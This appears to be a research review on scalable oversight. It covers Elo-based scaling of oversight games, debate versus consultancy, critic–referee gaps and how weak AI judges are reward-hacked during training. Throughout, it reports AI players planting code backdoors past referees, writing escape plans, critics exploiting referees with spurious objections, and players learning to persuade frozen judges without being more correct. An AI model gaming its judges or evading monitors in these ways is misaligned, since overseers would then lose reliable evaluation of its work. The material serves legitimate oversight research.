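Another possibility is that the narrator couldn't distinguish a good escape plan from a mediocre one. It must have responded to some differences in quality, since stronger referees did better, but it may have responded less to those in the player's plans than to those in the referee's. In either case, the game only tests written plans, and a model that writes a convincing plan in a role-play may not be able to carry it out.

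### From two lines to a probability

The two lines give the probability that a single referee succeeds. Let the referee's general Elo be g, and let the player be Δ points ahead, at g + Δ. If both models are on the straight parts of their curves, their domain Elos are

E_referee = b_G + m_G g

E_player = b_H + m_H (g + Δ)

where b is the height of a line at g = 0 and m is its slope. The letters G and H come from "Guard" and "Houdini". Subtracting the first line from the second gives

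domain gap = (b_H − b_G) + (m_H − m_G) g + m_H Δ

and the Elo formula turns this gap into a probability of success.

The first term of the gap is the advantage the rules give to one side. The second depends on the referee's level, and the third on how far ahead the player is. Widening the general gap by one point puts the referee a further m_H domain points behind, so the effect depends only on the player's slope.

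The table below shows the results for four invented games. In each game, a referee and a player both rated 1200 are evenly matched.

| Referee's slope | Player's slope | Referee 1200, player 1300 | Referee 1200, player 1400 | Referee 1300, player 1400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 36% | 24% | 36% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 43% | 36% | 50% |
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 64% |
| 0 | 1 | 36% | 24% | 24% |

With equal slopes, the second term disappears and only the general gap matters. The referee wins 36 per cent of games against a player 100 points ahead, whether the two are rated 1200 and 1300 or 1300 and 1400. This is the only case in which the general gap alone is enough to predict success.

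In the third game, the player's line is flat, as in Debate. With m_H = 0, the formula reduces to

domain gap = (b_H − b_G) − m_G g

and Δ drops out. A referee rated 1200 wins half its games whether the player is 100 or 200 points ahead, and the only way to raise the success rate is to use a better referee. If the referee's line is flat instead, only the player's level matters. Backdoor Code comes close to this.

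When both models improve equally, the general gap stays the same, but the domain gap changes by m_H − m_G for every general point they gain. A constant general gap therefore becomes safer as the models improve if the referee's line is steeper, as in Mafia, Debate and Wargames, but more dangerous in Backdoor Code, where the player's line is steeper. To keep its success rate constant, a referee has to gain m_H/m_G general points for each point the player gains, so in a game like Backdoor Code it would have to improve much faster than the player.

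One can also turn the formula around and ask how large a gap is acceptable. If the required success rate corresponds to a lead of T domain points, the largest general gap is

Δ_max = [(b_G − b_H) + (m_G − m_H) g − T] / m_H

as long as the player's slope is positive. A success rate of 75 per cent requires a lead of 191 points. In the second game, with slopes of 1 and 0.5, a referee rated 1200 would need a player 382 points weaker than itself to reach that rate. A rule that a player may be no more than, say, 100 Arena points ahead of its referee would therefore mean something quite different in each game.

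Engels and colleagues conclude that oversight games should start in the referee's favour and have a steep line for the referee and a shallow one for the player. They express the first condition as a higher intercept for the referee. But when the slopes differ, the line with the higher intercept may not be higher in the range where people will use the models, which is the range that matters. Suppose the referee leads by 150 points when both models are rated 1200, and the slopes are 0.2 for the referee and 1 for the player. The lines cross at about 1388, and above that rating the game favours the player.

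### How far the lines can be extended

The player outranks the referee in 91 of the 196 possible pairings of the 14 models, but by at least 200 points in only 8. The experiment therefore contains few cases of a weak referee facing a much stronger player, which is the situation the law is meant to predict.

With a gap of 400 points, even the weakest of the 14 models, rated 1103, would face a player rated 1503, which is 126 points above the strongest model in the experiment. The strongest would face a player rated 1777. At that distance, small errors in the slope of the player's line matter a great deal. If the true slope differed from the fitted one by 0.3, the player's predicted domain Elo 400 points beyond the data would be off by 120 points. The referee could then win 33 or 67 per cent of games predicted to be even.

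The upper end of each line also depends on just three models rated above 1300, two of them versions of Gemini 2.0 Flash. Google and Meta made 11 of the 14 models, so a trait shared by one company's models could look like an effect of general ability. Sampling error in the Arena ratings matters much less, since the reported intervals extend at most 8 points either way.

Extending the lines can also give implausible results. For a 400-point gap, Engels and colleagues estimated success rates of 13.5 per cent in Mafia and 10.0 per cent in Backdoor Code, and a single referee would do no better than the chains behind these figures. Their remark that random play almost never wins these games is hard to reconcile with the rules.

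In Mafia, villagers who voted at random would have two chances to catch the liar. If the game starts with a night, five players are left at the first vote and three at the second. With ties broken at random, the villagers win with probability 1/5 + 4/5 × 1/3, or 47 per cent. If it starts with a day, they win 38 per cent of the time. A skilled liar could persuade them to vote worse than randomly, so 13.5 per cent isn't impossible, but villagers who voted at random would win about three times as often.

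The estimate for Backdoor Code is harder to defend. As Engels and colleagues describe the game, every program that reaches the referee contains a fault. A referee that guessed at random would catch half of them, and would also win whenever the player failed to produce a working fault. A referee that flagged every program would never lose, because the game has no penalty for false alarms, but it would be useless in practice because it would also reject sound programs. The domain Elo therefore partly measures how readily a model flags code. If more capable models are also more likely to avoid false alarms, that may help explain why the referee's line is nearly flat.

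Another weakness of the players' lines is that Engels and colleagues only prompted the models to deceive and did not train them to. They say training would have been more realistic, but they couldn't do it across the whole range because many of the models were proprietary. A flat line might mean that general ability doesn't help a player, or that prompting doesn't bring out the ability that stronger models have. The difference matters most for Debate and Wargames, where the encouraging results depend on a flat or nearly flat player line. One of the 14 models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, often refused to play Wargames, so Engels and colleagues left it out of that game.

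Developers have since released much more capable models, and the lines could fail for them in several ways. If a game has an upper plateau, newer models may already be on it. In Backdoor Code, they may produce working faults almost every time, which would remove the main source of the player's steep slope. In Wargames, the narrator outranked all but one of the 14 models on the Arena, but it would be far weaker than today's players and might no longer follow their plans.

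Even entering a new model's rating into the old formula can give a wrong prediction, because the zero point of the Arena scale is arbitrary and the formula's second term contains the referee's rating itself. If every model's rating were 50 points higher in a later edition of the leaderboard, the general gap would stay the same, but the predicted domain gap would change by 50 × (m_H − m_G), which is zero only when the games have equal slopes.

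A line also describes a typical model at a given rating, and individual models can be better or worse. A referee whose domain Elo is 50 points above the line wins 57 per cent of the time against a player that would be an even match for the typical referee. In a game where the referee's slope is 0.5, 100 extra Arena points would raise its domain Elo by the same 50 points.

The slopes differ so much between games that one can't safely reuse them for a new task. To find the new slopes, one has to run the game with several models and check the results against an answer key, which already shows how well those models referee. The general rating is then mainly useful for estimating how models that haven't played would do.

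## Do tests on the judging task predict more than a general rating?

An experimenter with an answer key can test models on judging instead of using a general rating. A simple test is to show a referee some answers and count how many it classifies correctly. The test is most useful if it also predicts whether a protocol such as debate will make that referee more accurate.

Two studies from 2024 had suggested that the effect of debate depends on the referee in a complicated way. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) gave debaters a text that the referee couldn't see. According to Carro and colleagues, debates between stronger models helped weaker referees in this setting, and optimising the debaters for persuasiveness helped further. But persuasiveness is a property of the players, so it is little help in predicting how well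 a particular referee will judge them. The model referees' accuracy also started close to chance, which left plenty of room for improvement.

Kenton and colleagues, in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, also used tasks where the referee had the same information as the debaters. On these tasks, debate was little better than having the referee answer directly, and it could reduce accuracy when the referee was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. Carro and colleagues take this to mean that debate may work best at an intermediate capability gap. A referee's accuracy could still rise steadily with its general rating, even if the benefit from debate peaks at an intermediate gap.

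### Three candidate measures

Elasky and colleagues looked for a measurement that would predict when debate helps. In their version of debate, a player solves a problem and a second copy of the same model, the critic, says whether it agrees with the answer. The two then argue their positions, and the referee decides whether the answer is correct. The baseline, open consultancy, has no critic. In both, the referee sees the problem and the proposed answer.

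Accuracy would be a poor score here because most of the answers are right. If 74 of 100 answers are right, a referee that approves everything is 74 per cent accurate and useless. Elasky and colleagues therefore used macro-F1, which scores right and wrong answers separately and averages the two results:

F1 (right answers) = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN)

F1 (wrong answers) = 2·TN / (2·TN + FP + FN)

TP is the number of right answers the referee approves, and FN is the number it rejects. TN is the number of wrong answers the referee rejects, and FP is the number it approves. The referee that approves everything has an F1 of 85 per cent on right answers and zero on wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is about 43 per cent.

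There are three obvious ways to measure the gap on such a task:

- The difference in solve rates is the share of problems the player solves alone minus the share the referee solves alone.
- The generator–verifier gap is the player model's accuracy at checking answers minus its accuracy at producing them.
- The critic–referee gap is the critic's macro-F1 minus the macro-F1 of a referee that sees only the problem and the answer.

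### Results for five pairings

The table gives all three measures for each pairing, along with the gain in macro-F1 from replacing consultancy with debate. The generator–verifier and critic–referee gaps are calculated from the error rates and scores that Elasky and colleagues published. All values except the solve rates are in percentage points.

| Player and referee | Solve rates | Difference | Generator–verifier gap | Critic–referee gap | Gain from debate |
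|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7%, 65.2% | 8.5 | 15.7 | 19.5 | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5%, 12.5% | 50.0 | 28.4 | 15.9 | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 60.5%, 28.8% | 31.7 | 17.6 | 12.0 | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 67.7%, 59.0% | 8.7 | 12.1 | −6.1 | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 65.2%, 52.0% | 13.2 | 11.2 | 0.7 | −0.2 |

The first three gains are statistically significant and the last two are not. For those two, the experiment could reliably detect only gains of at least about 3 points with gpt-oss and 5 points with the smaller Qwen pair, so smaller gains remain possible.

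Where debate helped, it mainly made referees less likely to approve wrong answers. The share of all cases in which the referee approved a wrong answer was 7 to 10 points lower than with consultancy, while the share in which it rejected a right one changed by less than 3 points. If the verdicts were used as rewards in training, the player would be rewarded less often for wrong answers.

The difference in solve rates is almost the same for the larger Qwen pair and gpt-oss, so it doesn't distinguish the successes from the failures. A referee's ability to solve a problem is evidently a poor predictor of how much a critic can add to its judgement.

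Elasky and colleagues also reject the generator–verifier gap, because it is positive in all five pairings. A positive gap means only that the critic does better than automatic approval, since a critic that approved every answer would be right as often as the player and have a gap of about zero. The measure also leaves out the referee, and a good critic adds nothing if the referee is just as good.

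The critic–referee gap depends on both models and has a natural threshold at zero. When the gap is clearly above zero, the critic has information that could improve the referee's verdicts. In the three successful pairings, the critic was at least 12 points better than the referee alone. In the other two, the critic was slightly better or worse.

Despite this explanation, the published rates don't rule out the generator–verifier gap as a predictor. That gap is also larger in every successful pairing than in either failure, so a threshold of 14 points would have sorted all five pairings correctly. However, one would have had to choose that threshold after seeing the results, whereas zero is a reasonable threshold to choose in advance.

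Five pairings are too few to settle the question. There are ten ways to pick two failures out of five, so a measure unrelated to debate outcomes would rank both failures below all three successes one time in ten. With three independent measures of this kind, the chance that at least one does so is 27 per cent. The pairings also overlap, since Qwen3.5-35B appears once as referee and once as player. Outcomes varied by task too, with both logic pairings succeeding but only one of the three code pairings. Elasky and colleagues call their result a hypothesis and say that they can't cleanly separate the critic–referee gap from broader differences in capability. They didn't test leaderboard ratings as a fourth measure.

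### Changing only the referee

A follow-up experiment gives stronger evidence because it keeps the answers, the critic and the arguments fixed. Elasky and colleagues took the debates from the larger Qwen pairing and had either Qwen3.5-35B or Qwen3.5-122B judge them, using either the original prompt or a simpler one. The critic's macro-F1 was about 85.6 per cent throughout.

| Referee and prompt | Referee alone | Critic–referee gap | With debate | Gain over consultancy |
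|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, original | 66.1% | 19.5 | 83.3% | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, simpler | 74.6% | 11.0 | 84.7% | +7.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, simpler | 78.8% | 6.8 | 83.9% | +1.9 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, original | 80.1% | 5.5 | 83.7% | +3.3 |

The gain shrinks as the gap narrows, although the last two rows are in the opposite order and the gain of 1.9 points is within sampling error. Scores with debate hardly vary, so the gain depends mostly on how well the referee does without a critic. The gap does too, so some agreement between the two is to be expected.

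The prompt alone had a large effect. The original included instructions to distrust the player's defence and work through an example independently. Removing these instructions raised the 35B referee's solo score by 8.5 points, and Elasky and colleagues treat the resulting gain of 7.3 points as the better estimate for this pairing. The same change lowered gpt-oss-20B's solo score by 6.9 points, perhaps partly because the longer prompt had helped it format its verdicts properly.

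A general rating would not reflect these effects, because a model's rating is the same whatever the prompt. It would also put the gap at zero when Qwen3.5-122B referees its own answers, yet debate produced a small but significant gain in that case under the original prompt. The model did better as critic than as referee, possibly because the two roles had different instructions.

### Whether the referee checks the critic's claims

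A good critic helps only if the referee can use its criticism properly. One of the programming problems in Elasky and colleagues' experiment asks for a tree with a given number of nodes and a given total of subtree sizes. The player's program accepted some totals that are too small to be possible. When the Qwen3.5-35B referee judged alone, it went through the examples in the problem and approved the program. In the debate, the critic pointed out the correct minimum total. The referee worked out the minimum for itself, tried an impossible total and found that the program built a tree with a different total.

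The gpt-oss referee did much worse on another problem. The critic correctly objected that the player's program fails when the input is zero. The referee replied with a table of test results in which the program had a special rule for zero and printed the right answer, but the program contains no such rule. The referee approved the program with 99 per cent confidence.

Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus review samples of the transcripts to see how common each behaviour was. Among correct verdicts, the three referees that benefited from debate had done some checking of their own in 78 to 100 per cent of cases, with or without a critic. The gpt-oss referee did so in 67 to 82 per cent of cases without a critic but only 16 to 31 per cent with one. Qwen3-4B did so in 61 to 67 per cent of cases without a critic and 25 to 53 per cent with one. When these two referees did no checking, they tended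 only to summarise the critic's opinion.

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate needs both a better critic and a referee that checks. This seems plausible, but the experiment can't show that each is necessary, because both conditions held in the three successful pairings and neither held in the other two. The review also relied on a single model, and nobody had compared its labels with human ones.

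Macro-F1 doesn't show whether a referee checked the critic's verdict or copied it. A referee that repeated the critic's verdict would get the critic's score, and the successful referees scored within 3 points of their critics. Gemini 3 Flash made 10 errors in 120 debates and its critic made 11. If the critic is honest, copying works about as well as checking and takes less work. Checking matters when the critic may be trying to mislead. This experiment didn't test that case, because its critics could choose their own position and their instructions said they could win by agreeing with a correct answer.

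When a referee approved a wrong answer on the logic puzzles, it had almost always accepted the player's proposed rule and tested the answer against that rule instead of against the puzzle's own examples.

### People and weaker models

Carro and colleagues measured each referee's accuracy immediately before and after a debate. They recruited about 690 people for five experiments and kept 507 responses after exclusions, including 92 from people who judged an ordinary debate and then answered the same question again. Model referees judged debates on the same set of questions. The table includes only models without planted beliefs.

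| Referee | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |

Only the changes for GPT-5.2, Gemma-3-4B and people are statistically significant. Among the people, 19 moved from the false statement to the true one and 4 moved the other way.

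With 92 people, an accuracy of 57.6 per cent could be the result of guessing. The debate group started 10 points below the consultancy group and finished 9 points above it, but a 9-point difference between groups of this size could also be chance. The improvement within the debate group is better supported than the claim that debate turns people into accurate referees. Most of the models were far more accurate than the people, even when debate lowered the models' accuracy. An experimenter choosing a referee would care more about final accuracy than about improvement.

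These results also show that a referee's solo accuracy isn't enough to predict how debate will change it. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 had solo accuracies less than 2 points apart, but only GPT-5.2 improved with debate. When the instructions planted a true or false belief about the topic, GPT-4o rose from 53.8 to 60.9 per cent, while GPT-5.2 stayed at about 52 per cent. As with the Qwen referees, the effect of debate depended on the instructions as well as the model.

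The critic–referee gap can't easily explain these differences. Carro and colleagues assigned the debaters opposite sides, so neither was giving its own verdict on the answer. Elasky and colleagues say their measure doesn't transfer cleanly to this kind of debate.

In an appendix on capability asymmetry, Carro and colleagues defend using leaderboards to define the gap but call the measure imperfect. Their evidence that the referees were weaker is the model referees' leaderboard scores, the human referees' lack of expertise, and accuracy before the debate. They consider the gap largest for human referees and open-source models and smallest for proprietary models.

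This ordering is rough, partly because people have no leaderboard rating. It doesn't even predict the direction of the effect. People and Gemma-3-4B are both in the group with the largest gap, but people gained 16 points and Gemma lost 25. Carro and colleagues suggest that the open-source models were too weak to evaluate the arguments and that Claude Sonnet 4 was too close to the debater, Claude Opus 4.5, to benefit. But GPT-5.2 improved, even though it is newer and generally stronger than Sonnet 4 and so was probably at least as close to the debater. Carro and colleagues call their interpretation tentative because they didn't vary the gap directly, and they note that people and models differ in more than capability.

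### When the players settle the question themselves

The referee's ability matters less if the protocol leaves it little to decide. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared debate with a protocol in which two models try to agree. The models look for the source of their disagreement, such as a premise or a step in the reasoning. On each turn, a model can keep its own answer or adopt the other's. The discussion ends when they agree or after five turns. The referee then reads it and gives an answer.

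Jiang and colleagues took questions from three sets of expert-level problems and kept 620 cases in which one model was right and the other wrong. Across two pairs of players and two weak referees, the collaborative protocol led to the right answer 62.1 per cent of the time, compared with 49.2 per cent for debate.

They then added GPT-4 as a third referee for one pair of players, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and ranked the referees by how many questions each could answer alone. The collaborative protocol beat debate by 6.3 points on average for the weakest referee, but debate was better by 3.7 and 2.8 points for the other two.

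The explanation lies in how often the players agree. The probability of a right verdict is approximately

P(both players end on the right answer) + P(they still disagree) × q

where q is the chance that the referee picks the right side of a remaining disagreement. The players reached agreement in at least 96 per cent of cases, so q hardly mattered. GPT-4o-mini accepted the answer that GPT-4o and Claude had agreed on in 363 of 365 cases. On SuperGPQA, one of the three question sets, GPT-4o-mini and the much smaller Gemma-3-4B both scored 64.7 per cent with the collaborative protocol. With debate, where the players never change their answers, they scored 68.3 and 52.0 per cent.

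A weak referee therefore gains from leaving the decision to the players, but it also adopts their mistakes. On the hardest questions, from Humanity's Last Exam, the collaborative protocol was right less than 40 per cent of the time with this pair, while Claude's initial answer was right 63.6 per cent of the time. Jiang and colleagues assume that the players are generally honest and acknowledge that the protocol is as vulnerable as debate if they aren't.

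The ranking of referees is also unreliable. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Gemma answered 33 of 126 correctly and GPT-4o-mini answered 31. On SuperGPQA, the order was reversed. Referees can be ranked by their accuracy when answering the relevant task alone, but differences this small mean very little.

### A worked audit

Elasky and colleagues recommend measuring the critic–referee gap on a small labelled sample before using debate. The sample should be the player's own answers to the kind of problem the referee will judge. Someone must establish which answers are right, and then the referee and the critic each assess all of them separately.

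Suppose the sample has 200 answers, of which 140 are right and 60 are wrong, with these invented results:

| | Right answers approved | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers approved | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referee alone | 126 | 14 | 30 | 30 |
| Critic | 133 | 7 | 18 | 42 |

The referee's F1 is 85.1 per cent (252/296) on right answers and 57.7 per cent (60/104) on wrong ones, giving a macro-F1 of 71.4 per cent. The critic's F1 is 91.4 per cent on right answers and 77.1 per cent on wrong ones, giving a macro-F1 of 84.2 per cent. The critic–referee gap is 12.8 points.

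A gap measured on 200 answers has a wide margin of error, judging by Elasky and colleagues' confidence intervals for the effect of showing a referee the critic's first message. Those intervals extended about 4 points either way for the larger Qwen pair, tested on 976 problems, and about 10 points for the logic pairings, tested on 120. Both widths correspond to a standard error of roughly 60/√n points, where n is the number of problems. If the same formula holds for the critic–referee gap, the standard error with 200 answers is 4.2 points and the 95 per cent interval runs from about 4 to 21 points, so the critic is probably better, but by an uncertain amount.

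To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true gap of d points at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the audit needs about

n = (2.8 × 60 / d)²

answers. The factor 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the significance level, and 0.84, for the chance of detection.

| True gap (points) | Labelled answers needed |
|---|---|
| 20 | 70 |
| 15 | 125 |
| 12 | 200 |
| 10 | 280 |
| 5 | 1,130 |
| 3 | 3,140 |

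A few hundred answers would be enough to detect gaps like those in the three successful pairings. With gpt-oss, where the critic was 6.1 points worse than the referee, it would take about 760 answers to establish that the critic was really worse. An audit of 100 answers that finds no significant gap is therefore very weak evidence that there isn't one.

The calculation assumes the sample contains a reasonable number of wrong answers. If the player is right 95 per cent of the time, a sample of 200 contains only ten, and changing the verdict on one of them can move the macro-F1 by nearly 4 points. The audit would then need a larger sample. Selecting extra wrong answers would help show whether the referee can spot them, but the macro-F1 would no longer describe the usual mix of answers.

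Once the labelled sample exists, one can also measure the gain directly by showing the referee the critic's first message. This is a better test of whether the critic helps, and it doesn't require a full debate. In Elasky and colleagues' successful pairings, the first message accounted for almost all the benefit, and later rebuttals changed between 1 and 6 per cent of verdicts. With the Gemini models, the shorter version cost about $0.13 per problem and the full debate $0.49. The critic–referee gap is more useful for screening, because five critics and five referees form 25 pairs, but ten solo tests are enough to find the promising ones.

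The same run gives some evidence about whether the referee copies the critic. In the example, the critic is wrong about 25 of the 200 answers. A referee that copies it will be wrong about all 25, while one that checks should correct some of them. If the referee corrects 10, its correction rate is 40 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from about 23 to 59 per cent. However, these errors would all be unintentional. A critic that deliberately misled the referee, or players trained against the referee, could produce errors that are harder to catch.

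## How does the gap move while the players are being trained?

An audit describes the answers a player was giving at the time of sampling, and training changes how the player answers. In self-play, the player learns from the referee's verdicts while the referee's parameters often stay frozen. Suppose the referee approves 30 per cent of wrong answers at the start. Those answers probably share some feature that leads this referee to approve them. Training reinforces whatever the referee approves, so the player will produce more answers with that feature. The referee's error rate then rises even though the referee hasn't changed.

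Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, followed this process on competition-style mathematics problems. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's verdicts serve as the reward. Reward hacking means earning more reward by exploiting the referee's mistakes. The player was a Google model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the referee was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, frozen throughout. The referee solved 66.7 per cent of the held-out problems itself. The player started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so the gap reversed early in training. The researchers used an answer key only to measure the referee, not to train the player.

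They compared three formats:

- A solver works alone, and the referee decides whether its final answer is right.
- A critic reads the solution and argues against it in at most 50, 100 or 150 words before the referee decides.
- The solver also writes a rebuttal to the critic before the referee decides.

The solver and the critic are the same model with different instructions. The referee judges each game eight times. The solver's reward, r, is the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's is 1 − r. In a comparison run, the answer key replaces the referee.

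### Why reward needs a second measure

Because mistaken approvals earn reward too, Kenton and colleagues also tracked the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely the verdicts match the ground truth:

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is computed from the same four counts as macro-F1. It is 1 when every verdict is right, 0 when the verdicts are unrelated to the truth and −1 when every verdict is wrong. It falls if the referee starts approving more wrong answers or if a critic persuades the referee to reject more right ones. Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking as a fall in MCC over the course of training.

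The table shows how this works with invented results for 1,000 new answers at each of three points in training.

| | Right, approved | Right, rejected | Wrong, approved | Wrong, rejected | Approval rate | Accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 594 | 66 | 102 | 238 | 69.6% | 66.0% | 0.62 |
| Middle | 662 | 58 | 140 | 140 | 80.2% | 72.0% | 0.47 |
| End | 653 | 27 | 256 | 64 | 90.9% | 68.0% | 0.26 |

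The approval rate alone suggests that the player is getting steadily better at mathematics. If the referee still had its original error rates, the 80.2 per cent in the middle row would mean that 84 per cent of the answers were right, but only 72 per cent were.

The same counts give an effective gap, the gap implied by results rather than by general ability. If each wrong answer is a game that the referee wins by rejecting it, the Elo formula puts the referee 147 points ahead at the start, level with the player in the middle and 241 points behind at the end. The player gains 388 points on the referee, although its accuracy ends only 2 percentage points higher.

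The MCC has a weakness of its own, which is easier to see in another form:

MCC = (TPR − FPR) × √(a(1 − a) / (v(1 − v)))

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) can change with the player's accuracy even when the referee's error rates stay the same. If the referee approves 90 per cent of right answers (TPR) and 30 per cent of wrong answers (FPR) throughout training, a rise in the player's accuracy from 66 to 90 per cent lowers the MCC from 0.62 to 0.49. A rise to only 75 per cent, closer to what happened in the Gemini experiment, would lower it to 0.60. Reporting TPR − FPR as well would make clear whether a change in the MCC came from the referee or from the player's accuracy.

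### Training with and without a critic

| Training signal | Reward | MCC | Accuracy | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referee, solver alone | Keeps rising | Falls steadily | Rises, then falls | 72.6% |
| Referee, solver and critic | Rises less | Stable for much longer | Rises, then levels off | 74.7% |
| Answer key | Not from a referee | Not applicable | Rises, then levels off | 77.3% |

The critic recovered about 45 per cent of the difference in peak accuracy between the lone solver and the answer key. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the 2 extra points. Without an answer key, nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that holds its peak is safer than one that must be stopped at the right moment.

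A difference in solve rates would have been misleading here. At peak accuracy, the solver trained alone was 6 points ahead of the referee and the solver trained with a critic was 8 points ahead, yet the referee's verdicts stayed more reliable in the second case. Later, the accuracy of the solver trained alone fell, which narrowed its lead while the referee's verdicts got worse.

The comparison isn't entirely even, because training with a critic used a quarter of the learning rate and only about half of each batch trained the solver. Slower training may therefore explain some of the delay in the MCC's decline. It would not so easily explain the higher peak, but the evidence for that peak comes from three runs without a critic and four with one. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9 per cent probability that the critic raised the peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because the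 calculation treats repeated attempts at the same question as independent.

The lone solver learned to influence the verdict without getting more answers right. The referee's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, so a frozen referee can still behave differently as its input changes. Critics also learned to influence the verdict, and in preliminary runs with no word limit, the critic soon won almost every game. Kenton and colleagues think debate training leads to this by default unless something restricts the players.

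They also repeated the experiment with a weakened referee, which had no hidden reasoning and had to answer in fewer than 50 words. The MCC was least stable with the solver alone, more stable with a critic, and most stable with a critic and a rebuttal. Accuracy followed the same order. With the standard referee, the rebuttal had made no difference.

With the rebuttal, the weakened referee's MCC started lower than the standard referee's did with only a critic, but fell about as fast. The solver still reached almost the same accuracy in both cases. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the rate of decline may matter more than the level, but a single measurement before training gives only the level.

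### Two other studies of debate training

Wells and colleagues (2026) also used reinforcement learning to train debaters on mathematics with a weaker model as referee. According to Kenton and colleagues, the solver's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to exploit the referee with spurious objections. Such exploitation can lower the solver's reward while its answers improve, so a falling reward can be a warning sign as well as a rising one. The MCC would fall in either case.

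Kenton and colleagues think the choice of problems explains part of the difference between the two studies. Qwen3-30B, the player in the Wells study, could already solve most of that study's easier problems. Kenton and colleagues believe this is why Wells and colleagues handicapped the player by limiting the length of its reasoning.

The older self-play experiment by Arnesen and colleagues shows that players can improve a great deal while the referee becomes more accurate. They rated versions of the debater from different stages of training in a round-robin tournament. The implied win rate against an average opponent rose from 31 per cent for the first version to 67 per cent for the last, a gain of about 260 Elo points. The referee was 4 percentage points more accurate when judging the last version than the first. The rating compares debaters only with each other, so this gain doesn't mean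 the referee fell 260 points behind.

The trained debater quoted nearly twice as many words from the hidden story, so part of its new skill was supplying evidence. The consultants also became more convincing. The referee sided with them 36 per cent of the time before this training and about half the time afterwards, but its judgments became no more accurate.

Arnesen and colleagues helped to tell these two kinds of improvement apart by having GPT-4o, which had played no part in the training, judge the same players. Win rates under the two referees had a correlation of 0.98 for the debaters but 0.51 for the consultants, who had apparently learned what convinced the training referee in particular.

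### Does a wider gap speed up the drift?

If drift depended mainly on the capability gap, a referee with a bigger lead over its player would last longer. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) tested this on grade-school mathematics problems, with eight frozen referees and small players of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. In 11 of the 12 pairings, the referee was at least as large as the player.

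The players hardly improved at solving problems, but the share of their wrong answers that the referees approved rose from 16–56 per cent at the start of training to 47–99 per cent later. With a 3-billion-parameter referee, approval of the smaller player's answers to held-out problems rose from 57 to 91 per cent, while their accuracy fell from 33 to 25 per cent. The effective gap can therefore move in a player's favour without the player overtaking the referee in general ability.

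Wang measured each referee's lead by comparing its skill at separating right answers from wrong ones with how often the player solved the problems. In one planned comparison, the referee with the larger lead reached the same degree of failure 3.5 times sooner. How badly a referee was eventually fooled correlated more strongly with its skill at separating right answers from wrong ones (a rank correlation of −0.69) than with its lead (−0.30).

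Twelve pairings are too few to separate the two explanations statistically, and only one referee was smaller than its player. The weakened Gemini referee doesn't separate them either, because weakening a referee both lowers its skill and widens the gap.

Drift also doesn't appear in every run. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) used a referee whose confidence had been matched to its accuracy on answers by four other models. Over 100 training steps, the average reward stayed 4 to 6 points below the new player's true accuracy. A longer run might end differently, but this result is a reason to measure drift rather than assume a fixed rate.

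### Keeping the measurement up to date

The most direct remedy is to keep some labelled questions out of training, have the current player answer them at regular intervals, and recalculate the MCC each time. Fresh answers are needed because a frozen referee would judge the old answers much as it did before. Questions of the same kind as those used in training should be enough to reveal the drift. Kenton and colleagues found that learning to convince the referee carried over to unseen problems more readily than learning to solve them did.

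In the invented example, an 80 per cent chance of detecting the first fall in MCC, from 0.62 to 0.47, requires about 640 labelled answers at each point. Detecting the later fall to 0.26 requires only about 110, but by then the referee is approving most wrong answers. Labelling this many answers is easy when a program can check them but expensive when an expert has to.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post about the Gemini experiment, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest using a stronger model as a stand-in for the answer key when a task has none. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) did this with gpt-oss-120b. Players earned almost the maximum reward from every training referee, but the stronger model's ratings rose only for players whose referee had reasoned before judging. Even that improvement is uncertain because, according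 to Wang, some of those players did well with the stronger model partly by producing adversarial outputs that fooled it too.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, shows how far such errors can spread. Zhou trained Qwen3-4B on its own verdicts while suppressing its written reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. Its approval rate rose from 72 to 94 per cent, while its accuracy stayed near 20 per cent. The larger Qwen3-14B, which took no part in the training, approved 57 per cent of the wrong answers before the training and 77 per cent afterwards. Anyone using Qwen3-14B's verdicts in place of the answer key would therefore have seen progress that hadn't happened.

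Players can be re-rated periodically without labels by having versions from different stages of training play each other. This can reveal changes in ability that don't appear in self-play scores, since two players that improve together may each keep winning half their games. Kenton and colleagues paired solvers and critics from slightly different stages and found that the solver stopped improving about 40 per cent of the way through training and the critic after about 25 per cent. But the same frozen referee decides these games, so a higher rating may reflect better answers or only more persuasive ones.

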